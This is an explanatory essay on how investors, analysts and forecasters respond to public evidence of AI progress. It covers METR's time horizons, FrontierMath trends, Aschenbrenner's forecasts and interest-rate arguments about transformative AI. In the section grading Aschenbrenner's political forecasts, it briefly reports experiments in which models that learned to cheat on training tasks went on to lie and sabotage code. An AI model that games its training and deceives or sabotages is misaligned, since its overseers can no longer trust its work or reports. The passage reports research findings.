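# How markets and experts respond to public evidence of AI progress

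## How public evidence should reach prices and forecasts

Every month, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and outside researchers release test scores, products and sales figures that provide evidence of how fast AI systems are improving. Investors use this evidence to price shares and bonds, financial analysts use it to forecast companies' earnings, and expert forecasters use it to put probabilities on future events. People disagree about whether these groups give it enough weight. Some think most of them have underweighted trends that anyone could see. Others infer from market prices, particularly long-term interest rates, that transformative AI (AI that greatly accelerates economic growth or threatens human survival) is probably not near. Still others doubt that the measured trends are a good guide to AI's economic effects, and think caution about them is justified.

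Choosing between these views requires an explanation of how information gets into prices and a way to tell whether a forecast has moved far enough.

### Public, private and unnoticed information

Information is public if anyone willing to look could have found it at the time, and private if only insiders or selected outsiders had it. Both kinds appear in a 2026 study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating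 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In October, an ordinary investor could judge only from the released models.

On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A forecaster who missed the acceleration in October may have lacked the data, but that would not excuse ignoring the published estimate in December.

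Even public information may go unread. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019), a review of research on how investors use company reports, splits the work into three steps. An investor has to learn that a disclosure exists (awareness), obtain it and extract the relevant item (acquisition), and work out what it means for the value of the firm (integration). Each step takes time or money. Blankespoor and colleagues looked at days when many companies announce earnings at once and found signs that even sophisticated investors have to ration their attention.

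Their review covers company disclosures, but they expect similar frictions elsewhere, and AI test results seem to be a clear example. A chart of model performance is easy to download, but it is hard to work out what it implies for a chipmaker's profits in three years, and few people have both the technical and the financial knowledge to try.

### The main public signals of AI capability

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models released months apart. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026 with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). A benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's own tasks, and it is uncertain how well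 that predicts performance in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

A **scaling law** is an empirical formula that links a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. A common form is error = E + kC^(−b), where C is the amount of computation and E is the error that more computation cannot remove. Researchers estimate E, k and b from smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the removable part of the error by the same proportion, which is about 11% if, for example, b = 0.05. The formula usually measures error in predicting text, so it does not directly forecast which jobs a larger model will be able to do.

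*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI model's **time horizon**. METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's probability of success changes with the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty. It is easy to misread as the time a model can work unattended, or as a sign that the model can do any office job of that length.

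Extrapolating the time horizon can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a steady line on the usual chart can hide uneven progress.

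The measure also ran short of hard tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgment. When one task required them to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

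**Model releases** let customers try a system for themselves and make public results that only the developer had seen, so researchers compare market prices around release days with prices on other days. But not all the evidence becomes public on release day. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model and skips some.

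**Revenue** measures what customers will pay, and is the signal closest to what investors care about. It tends to lag behind capability because firms take time to adopt a new tool, and it also depends on pricing and competition. Listed companies must publish regular accounts, while private ones choose what to disclose. Anthropic was private until its stock market flotation, which Newsroom America described on 20 November 2026 as recent.

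### What an efficient price would contain

The standard theory of how such signals enter prices is the efficient market hypothesis. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. The mechanism is competition. If traders see a sign that a company will be worth more, and the price does not yet include it, they buy, and their buying raises the price until the opportunity is gone. The hypothesis comes in three strengths, according to which information the price is supposed to contain:

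| Form | What prices already reflect | What should earn no reliable excess return |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices and returns | Buying a chipmaker because its shares have been rising |
| Semi-strong | All public information | Buying it after reading a published benchmark result |
| Strong | Private information as well | Buying it after seeing an unreleased model's scores |

The debate about public evidence of AI progress is mostly about the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect all public information. If an Anthropic employee could profit by trading on internal test results, that would be a counterexample only to the strong form, which holds that prices reflect private information too.

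Fama did not expect the efficient market hypothesis to be literally true. He called it an extreme null hypothesis, useful for finding the level of information at which it breaks down. In 1970 he judged that there was no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms. Efficiency does not require investors to agree. They can draw opposite conclusions from the same chart, and the market may still be efficient unless some of them consistently make better evaluations of available information than those implied by market prices. Anyone who claims to have beaten the market on AI has to meet that condition.

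Tests of market efficiency face the joint hypothesis problem. Judging whether a share earned too much requires an estimate of what it should have earned. In Fama's notation, the excess return is z = r − E(r | Φ), the actual return minus the return that investors could expect given the information Φ. Efficiency implies that z averages zero for anyone trading on Φ. But E(r | Φ) has to come from a theory of how investors price risk, so any test of efficiency also tests that theory. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which a security's expected return depends only on its exposure to movements in the whole market. If the data contradict the combination of efficiency and the pricing model, researchers cannot tell from the test which of the two is wrong.

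Suppose AI shares beat the market for five years after a run of strong benchmark results. Investors may have been slow to absorb the results, or they may have fully understood them and demanded a high return for holding shares that would have collapsed if progress had stalled. The average return alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The same difficulty affects arguments from bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reason that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. If so, low long-term rates mean either that such AI is far off or that the market is wrong. This inference relies on an economic model connecting interest rates to growth and the risk of death, so a critic can accept that rates are low but reject both conclusions by disputing the model.

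*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives a reason to doubt that prices could ever be perfectly informative. In its model, a risky asset pays u = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who do not pay see only the price, which rises when informed traders buy but also moves for unrelated reasons, such as changes in the asset's supply. Without those unrelated movements, the price would reveal θ to everyone for free, so nobody would pay c. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information and someone would gain by paying, so there would be no stable outcome.

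With some noise in the price, the market settles where informed and uninformed traders do equally well after costs. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". As long as some traders buy the information and others do not, their model gives its size:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in θ that the price captures, *a* is traders' risk aversion, and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, the price captures about 89% of what traders could know. Halving the cost raises this to about 95%.

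Blankespoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to public disclosures. If reading and understanding them takes work, investors must earn something for doing it. The theory therefore predicts a modest delay between the publication of an AI result and its full effect on prices. Anyone who claims that the market has seriously failed to respond has to show that the mispricing is larger than the cost of correcting it.

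### When a forecast has moved too little

Forecasts have no trading profits to correct their errors, but a coherent forecaster's probability today still equals the expected value of their probability tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on some AI model passing a difficult test by December. A new model is due next month. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be impressive, which would raise the estimate to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will disappoint, which would lower it to 10%. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which matches the current estimate. If the average were 30%, the forecaster's estimate should already be 30%.

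A related rule applies to prices. Fama notes that if a commodity future's price equals the commodity's expected price on the delivery date, the expected change in the futures price is zero. For shares, the expected return beyond what investors require for waiting and bearing risk is zero.

The condition concerns averages, so it allows an estimate to be more likely to move in one direction than the other. In the example, the estimate will probably fall, but if it rises, it will rise by a lot. A good forecaster's estimate can therefore fall slightly many times in a row and then rise sharply.

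A price or forecast underreacts when it moves in the right direction but by too little, so that later moves in the same direction are predictable. For example, a forecaster might see evidence that justifies raising a probability from 20% to 40%, raise it only to 30%, and then drift up to 40% over the following months without learning anything new. Someone who knew the forecaster had this habit could have predicted the later rise.

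Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned the idea into a statistical test. It asks whether revisions to forecasts predict the errors that remain:

outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If forecasters use all available information properly, β is zero. A positive β means that after an upward revision the outcome tends to be higher still, which is underreaction. A negative β means that revisions overshoot. Here is a made-up case with forecasts of the best AI score on four tests, in percentage points:

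| Test | Old forecast | New forecast | Outcome | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 50 | +6 | +4 |
| B | 60 | 62 | 61 | +2 | −1 |
| C | 35 | 33 | 33 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 55 | 49 | 46 | −6 | −3 |

The best-fitting line has α = 0 and β = 0.5. For every point the forecasters moved, the outcome was on average another half point in the same direction, so they made about two thirds of the move they should have made. Test B went the other way, which is normal. The errors average zero, so these forecasters were too slow to update but not too pessimistic overall.

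Forecasters can also underestimate progress when the test shows no underreaction to news. If their forecasts are always ten points too low, however much they revise them, α = 10 and β = 0. A long trend can produce such persistent errors. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that average forecasts of interest rates were systematically too high over decades in which rates fell, probably because forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. If forecasters adjusted only partly to rising AI scores, their forecasts would likewise be too low.

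The test can also give different results for a group and for its members. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence that professional forecasters and other groups adjust slowly. Bordalo and colleagues examined 22 series of economic and financial forecasts and found that the average forecast usually underreacted while individual forecasters typically overreacted. They explain that each person responds too strongly to their own information and not at all to what others have seen. For example, suppose four analysts each learn a different fact that justifies raising a forecast by 4 points, and each knows only their own. If each raises the forecast by 6, the average rises by 6, but the four facts together justified a rise of 16. A consensus estimate (the average of analysts' published forecasts) that adjusts slowly is therefore weak evidence that individual analysts do. Averages don't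 always underreact, either. Bordalo and colleagues cite earlier work in which upward revisions to consensus forecasts of long-term earnings growth preceded disappointment.

Judging forecasters requires many forecasts. One large miss proves very little, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events and six or more occur, there is reason to doubt the forecasts, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see that only about 1% of the time. But AI forecasts are seldom unrelated. A single advance in training methods can raise scores on twenty benchmarks in the same month. In the extreme case where all twenty events depend on that one advance, they will all occur together 10% of the time, and twenty bad misses are about as much evidence as one. Choosing the question after the result is known weakens the evidence further,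 because people disproportionately remember and quote the forecasts that failed.

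## The view that the trends were public and most people underweighted them

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming in AI. He said that others had called these people crazy, but that they had correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years because they "trusted the trendlines".

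His method was to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms had the effect of adding another half. Together they gave

growth in effective computation = 10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times a year

Aschenbrenner added gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. In four years, these gains had together produced the jump from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027 and found it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He wrote that believing this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

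When Aschenbrenner announced his essay, he wrote that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." Carl Shulman, an independent researcher on AI and economic growth, reached a similar view while discussing Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's interest-rate argument. From investors' statements and his own conversations with them, Shulman concluded that most of the money in AI shares, and a far higher proportion of the money in bonds, belonged to people who did not expect very powerful AI soon, or not confidently enough to bet on it. He said that some large funds did expect it but had too little money to set semiconductor share prices, and that investors who had foreseen how scaling would increase AI sales had already made a lot of money.

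The argument has four premises:

1. AI capability followed trends that researchers could measure.
2. The measurements were public.
3. Nobody knew of a strong reason for the trends to break.
4. People with money or reputations at stake planned for a break anyway.

If all four claims are true, many of the low forecasts were avoidable mistakes. But if there was a good reason to expect a break in the trends, planning for one was sensible even though it did not come.

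### How well the trends predicted later results

The trend in computing power has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's half. (Capacity at one site is only a rough guide to the computation that goes into one model.)

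Predicting ability from computing power is harder, because the formula doesn't specify how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from a researcher. Benchmarks allow a more direct test. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. At launch in late 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems.

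Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey puts the best score at the end of 2024 at 2.0%, or 24% including OpenAI's newly announced o3 model. A year later it was 40.7%. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to writer Benjamin Todd's scorecard of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Could someone at the end of 2025 have predicted the 94%? A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so a better choice is the log-odds scale:

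L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of problems solved and p / (1 − p) is the odds of solving one. If L rises in a straight line, the odds grow by the same factor every month. The percentage solved then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle.

As the score rose from 2% to 40.7% over twelve months, the odds rose from 0.020 to 0.686, a factor of about 34. Nine more months at that rate would multiply the odds by 34^0.75, or about 14, bringing them to 9.6, which corresponds to a score of 91%. This forecast uses only the two published scores and is very close to the actual 94%.

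But with o3's 24% as the starting point, the odds only about doubled during 2025, from 0.316 to 0.686. Nine more months at that pace give 55%. The choice of scale matters too. This table shows what nine more months of the 2025 trend predict for September 2026:

| Score at end of 2024 | Same gain in percentage points | Same growth in log-odds | Same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% | 390% |
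| 10% | 64% | 73% | 117% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% | 60% |

Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He attributes his error partly to not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. That rule works for low scores, where log-odds and ordinary logarithms nearly agree, but at high scores it produces the impossible figures in the last column.

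The argument for 2% as the right starting point is that o3's score came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it was not involved in that test, and that OpenAI may have used more computation, better supporting software or a different set of problems (180, against 290 in Epoch's later runs). OpenAI had announced two scores each for o3 and the smaller o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. A commenter from Epoch's side, replying to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, was fairly sure that the public had no way to get the higher performance out of o3-mini. That model scored 11% in Epoch's own run.

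Still, leaving out o3 would have meant ignoring public evidence that something had changed. A forecaster who followed the news more closely and included o3 would have made a worse extrapolation, which makes it harder to argue that the right forecast was obvious.

The later scores are also not fully comparable. In November 2025 Epoch let models process and produce ten times as much text on each problem, because they kept hitting the limit. This probably raised the 2025 result and made the year's trend steeper. Epoch made a larger change in June 2026, when it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 123 problems in the main set were corrected and five were removed. Scores rose across the board, although the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected main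 set that month.

To see how much the repairs could matter, suppose an extreme case in which no model could get credit for the flawed problems and models were equally good at the rest. Dividing the old scores by 0.58 then turns 40.7% into 70%, 2% into 3.4% and 24% into 41%. The log-odds forecasts for September 2026 become 98% from the low starting point and 85% from the high one. The true correction was probably smaller, but some of the apparent surprise of 2026 may have come from repairing the test.

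There is less reason to worry that OpenAI's models had learned the answers, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that on Tier 4, a separate and harder set, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is also a Tier 4 score, so it is not directly comparable with the other scores.

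Capability followed a trend in the sense that fast improvement continued and scores approached the maximum within two years. But reasonable ways of extrapolating that trend at the end of 2025 gave forecasts from about 53% to 91%, all below the actual result.

### Public data and reasons for a break

Most of the measurements were easy to find, and so was Aschenbrenner's interpretation of them. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised his essay for general readers in the month it appeared, with a warning that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection". But he said that the essay rested on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip", and San Francisco gossip is not public information. As a former OpenAI employee, he was also better placed than a pension fund to know which public facts to trust, so an outsider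 who could reproduce his arithmetic would not necessarily have been as confident in it.

The weakest premise may be that nobody knew of a strong reason for the trends to break. Aschenbrenner himself treated a shortage of training data as a significant uncertainty in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the chapter that sets out the trends. Computation that grows by half an order of magnitude a year also grows a hundredfold in four years, so at some point money or electricity will run short and the trend will have to end, though this arithmetic does not show when.

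More specific doubts came in October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that all models together had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch guessed that even with repeated runs, they would solve less than 70%. These figures described only the models of the day, and new ones arrived, though someone could have read them as a sign of a plateau. Some of the apparent ceiling may also have come from the flawed problems, which nobody had yet repaired.

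In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, pointed out that companies were training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that most of this work would be pointless if the models were close to learning on the job as people do. The spending suggested that the companies did not expect such learning soon. On this view, benchmark scores can keep rising because developers have prepared models for the kind of task being tested, while the general ability that employers need improves more slowly.

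Patel's argument predicts a gap between test scores and usefulness, so the rise in FrontierMath scores to 94% does not refute it. The higher scores do count against a cruder claim that was common at the time, that AI was "hitting a wall". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, observed in a 2026 post quoted in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* that prominent Americans had largely stopped saying this, but that it was still common in academia and among centre-left policy people.

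### Did investors plan for a plateau?

The claim about investors matters most for prices but has the least direct evidence. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "Nvidia analysts still think 2024 might be close to the peak", but he cited no survey of them in the essay's introduction. Shulman relied on what investors had said in public and to him. The two are not entirely independent sources, since Aschenbrenner thanks Shulman for formative discussions. Aschenbrenner has also since gained a large financial interest in the claim, because he now runs a hedge fund that bets on it.

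He repeated the charge in a November 2026 investor letter: "The gap between the AI labs and the markets is the widest since ChatGPT" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*). IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports his projection that Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter restrictions on AI. The consensus estimate for Anthropic's 2027 revenue was $130 billion.

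At first sight he expects nine times as much as the analysts. But his figure is a rate at the end of the year and theirs is a total for the whole year. The *Hindustan Times* article puts the $1.2 trillion at 15 times the current rate, which must therefore be about $80 billion. If the rate starts the year at r and grows steadily by a factor g, the year's revenue is

r × (g − 1) / ln g

With r = $80 billion and g = 15, revenue in 2027 is about $410 billion, roughly three times the consensus. In his restricted case, it is about $205 billion, or 1.6 times the consensus.

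If we apply the formula in reverse, the analysts' forecast of $130 billion in revenue requires the rate to grow about two and a half times during 2027, to around $200 billion. The analysts are therefore forecasting very fast growth, not a plateau, whatever investors believed in 2024. Aschenbrenner is forecasting even faster growth, and nobody can yet say which forecast is closer.

A low forecast also does not prove that the forecaster ignored the trend. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 could not decide between the two starting points for FrontierMath and gave equal weight to the resulting predictions, 55% and 91%. The average is 73%, 21 points below the actual result. This forecaster used all the evidence and was still too low, because progress followed the faster trend. Todd describes doing something similar in early 2025. He could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last,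 so he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such a miss counts as underweighting only if there was a reason at the time to give the faster trend more weight.

### Forecasts made before the results

One objection is that people choose their trends after the fact. Dozens of trends could have been extrapolated in 2024, and people no longer discuss the ones that didn't continue. The FrontierMath calculation is open to this objection because it uses a benchmark now known to have risen very fast, and it is easy to pick the best-fitting scale and starting point once the result is known.

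The best reply is to look at dated forecasts. Around the end of 2024, the survey that Epoch reviewed asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were mostly readers of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who took the trend seriously could therefore predict the next year's gain accurately.

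People who took AI trends seriously could also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid rise in AI capability and made many measurable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Their predictions were too high overall, while Todd's was far too low on FrontierMath, which suggests that extrapolating trends still requires a lot of judgment and can err in either direction.

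Aschenbrenner's essay is a useful test because his predictions covered so many subjects. Others, such as the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had made the argument from scaling before him, but he attached dates to a long chain of consequences. How well he did depends on which predictions one counts. Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026), listed four and judged that all had come true: spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese espionage against AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) examined a wider set and found that most technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not happened or had gone into reverse.

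| Forecast in June 2024 | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science | "Next generation or two" of models | Best score up from about 60% to 94% by May 2026 |
| AI infrastructure spending rivals the US defence budget | 2027 | Already true, according to Witt |
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | Open; models are still weak at research judgment |
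| The US government runs its own project to build human-level AI | 2027 or 2028 | Open, but no merger of the AI companies and no vast funding from Congress by May 2026 |
| US electricity production grows by tens of percent | 2030 | Open |
| AI is much more intelligent than people | 2030 | Open |

Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with seeing that models would gain from much longer thinking time, months before OpenAI released o1, its first model built on that idea. Aschenbrenner was also early in arguing that a shortage of electricity would hold back American data centres more than a shortage of chips.

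Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were less accurate. He expected the government to treat AI as a matter of national survival and tighten its control over the technology, but it loosened export controls on chips instead. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) has probably aged worst, and cites experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to lie and sabotage code. Aschenbrenner had years of measurements to extend for computing power and test scores, but nothing comparable for the behaviour of Congress.

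His successful technical forecasts are good evidence that the trends were informative in 2024, but weaker evidence that most people underweighted them. Several share one cause, companies' growing spending on computation, so they are not independent evidence. Some may also have come true without being unusual forecasts at the time. Dubach thinks that several were months ahead of general opinion, but that a careful reader of semiconductor research and chipmakers' investor presentations could have worked out most of them. Some of those readers were presumably investors.

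## The view that low interest rates show markets do not expect transformative AI soon

Aschenbrenner and Shulman relied mostly on investors' statements to judge what they believed. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish tried to infer investors' beliefs from the interest rates on long-term government bonds. In a January 2023 essay, they argued that these rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within the next 30 years. They later turned the essay into an academic paper, which they revised in June 2026.

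Interest rates on government bonds may reflect beliefs about AI. They depend partly on how rich people expect to be and whether they expect to be alive, and transformative AI could change both.

### Why growth and extinction would both raise rates

Someone who saves a dollar gives up what it would buy now and gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, and many would rather borrow. Rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

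To put numbers on this, economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−σ). Here c is a person's consumption, and σ measures how fast the value falls as consumption rises. If σ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. People also discount the future at a rate ρ, because they are impatient and because they may die before they can spend their savings. If consumption grows at rate g, people have no reason to save either more or less when

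1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^σ

This is close to a simpler formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With 2% growth, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. With 30% growth, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it is 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates by raising ρ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that incomes will otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest will repay $10 half the time and nothing the other half, or $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the borrower repays $20 half the time, or $10 on average.

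If people expect a disaster that they would survive, they may save more to prepare for it, which lowers rates rather than raising them. The argument therefore applies to extinction and rapid growth, but not to every way that AI could go badly.

### What rates would be under different forecasts

Investors do not know which future they will get. In the model, the price of a bond that pays $1 in h years is the average, over all possible futures, of

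(1 + ρ)^(−h) × (c_h / c_0)^(−σ)

where c_0 is consumption now, c_h is consumption in h years, and futures in which humanity is extinct count as zero. The interest rate follows from the price.

Averaging bond prices gives a much lower long-term interest rate than averaging the rates themselves. Suppose annual growth over the next 30 years is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, with corresponding interest rates of 3% and 31%. The average of those rates is 17%. But a 30-year bond is almost worthless if growth is 30%, so its price is about half what it would be if growth were certain to be 2%. Halving the price raises the 30-year rate from 3% to only 5.4%.

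Chow and colleagues based their yearly chances of transformative AI on the estimates of Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. They smoothed her 2022 figures into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%.

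The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

A short calculation shows where the 5.9% comes from. Cotra's probabilities leave a 37% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2052 (0.98^8 × 0.97^6 × 0.96^16). If a 30-year bond were worthless in every other case, its price would be 37% of normal, which adds about 3.4% a year. Since 1.028 × 1.034 = 1.063, the real rate would be 6.3%. The model gives exactly this figure if AI always causes extinction. If AI never does, the figure is 5.8%, because a bond that matures soon after AI arrives keeps some of its value. The risk of extinction therefore makes little difference to the result, while the arrival date makes a great deal:

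| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| About 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The last two rows assume that the same yearly chance continues for the whole 30 years. In the bottom row, this makes transformative AI about 98% likely by 2052. A belief that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 and no chance afterwards should raise the 30-year rate by only about 2.4 points. It could raise the ten-year rate by as much as 7 points, so ten-year bonds are a better test of very short timelines.

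The model's starting point of 2.8% is also well above the 1.6% that investors were actually getting. Chow and colleagues say this is a known problem with such simple models, and that the three-point difference between the two predictions is more informative than either level. That is reasonable, but anyone applying the argument then has to guess what rates would be without AI.

### Evidence from past growth

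Chow and colleagues tested the theory by comparing real interest rates with later economic growth. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and whose yields are therefore close to real rates. Earlier researchers had usually subtracted an estimate of expected inflation, which is hard to measure, from the yields on ordinary bonds. The data began in 1985 for the United Kingdom, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States.

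They also compared interest rates with growth without adjusting either for inflation, using data from 39 countries going back as far as 1954. The correlation was again positive, but they consider this weaker evidence because inflation affects both measures.

They acknowledge that the data points are not independent. A ten-year period starting in 2001 shares nine years with one starting in 2002, and the four economies tend to rise and fall together. Growth and real rates were both higher a few decades ago, so much of the pattern may come from one shared decline. The correlation could also arise because companies with many good investments to make borrow more, which raises interest rates, and the investments later produce growth. This could happen even if savers never thought about their future incomes.

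The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), is designed to isolate the effect of expected growth. It compares changes in professional growth forecasts with changes in real rates, and uses surprises in patenting as a source of changes in expected growth. It also uses inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates where there are no inflation-linked bonds. The results are similar.

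Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, list five earlier studies that found only a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. They note that these studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues still finds a positive relationship at medium terms. Chow and colleagues have a good reason to prefer longer terms, because over a few years, high rates set by a central bank slow the economy, which can hide any effect of growth on rates.

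But none of these studies includes a rich economy growing at anything like 30%. The data can support the direction of the effect, but any estimate of its size at that rate relies on the theory.

Evidence on extinction is even more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Neither measures how much people would save if everyone faced the same risk, and some might plan only for the case in which they survive.

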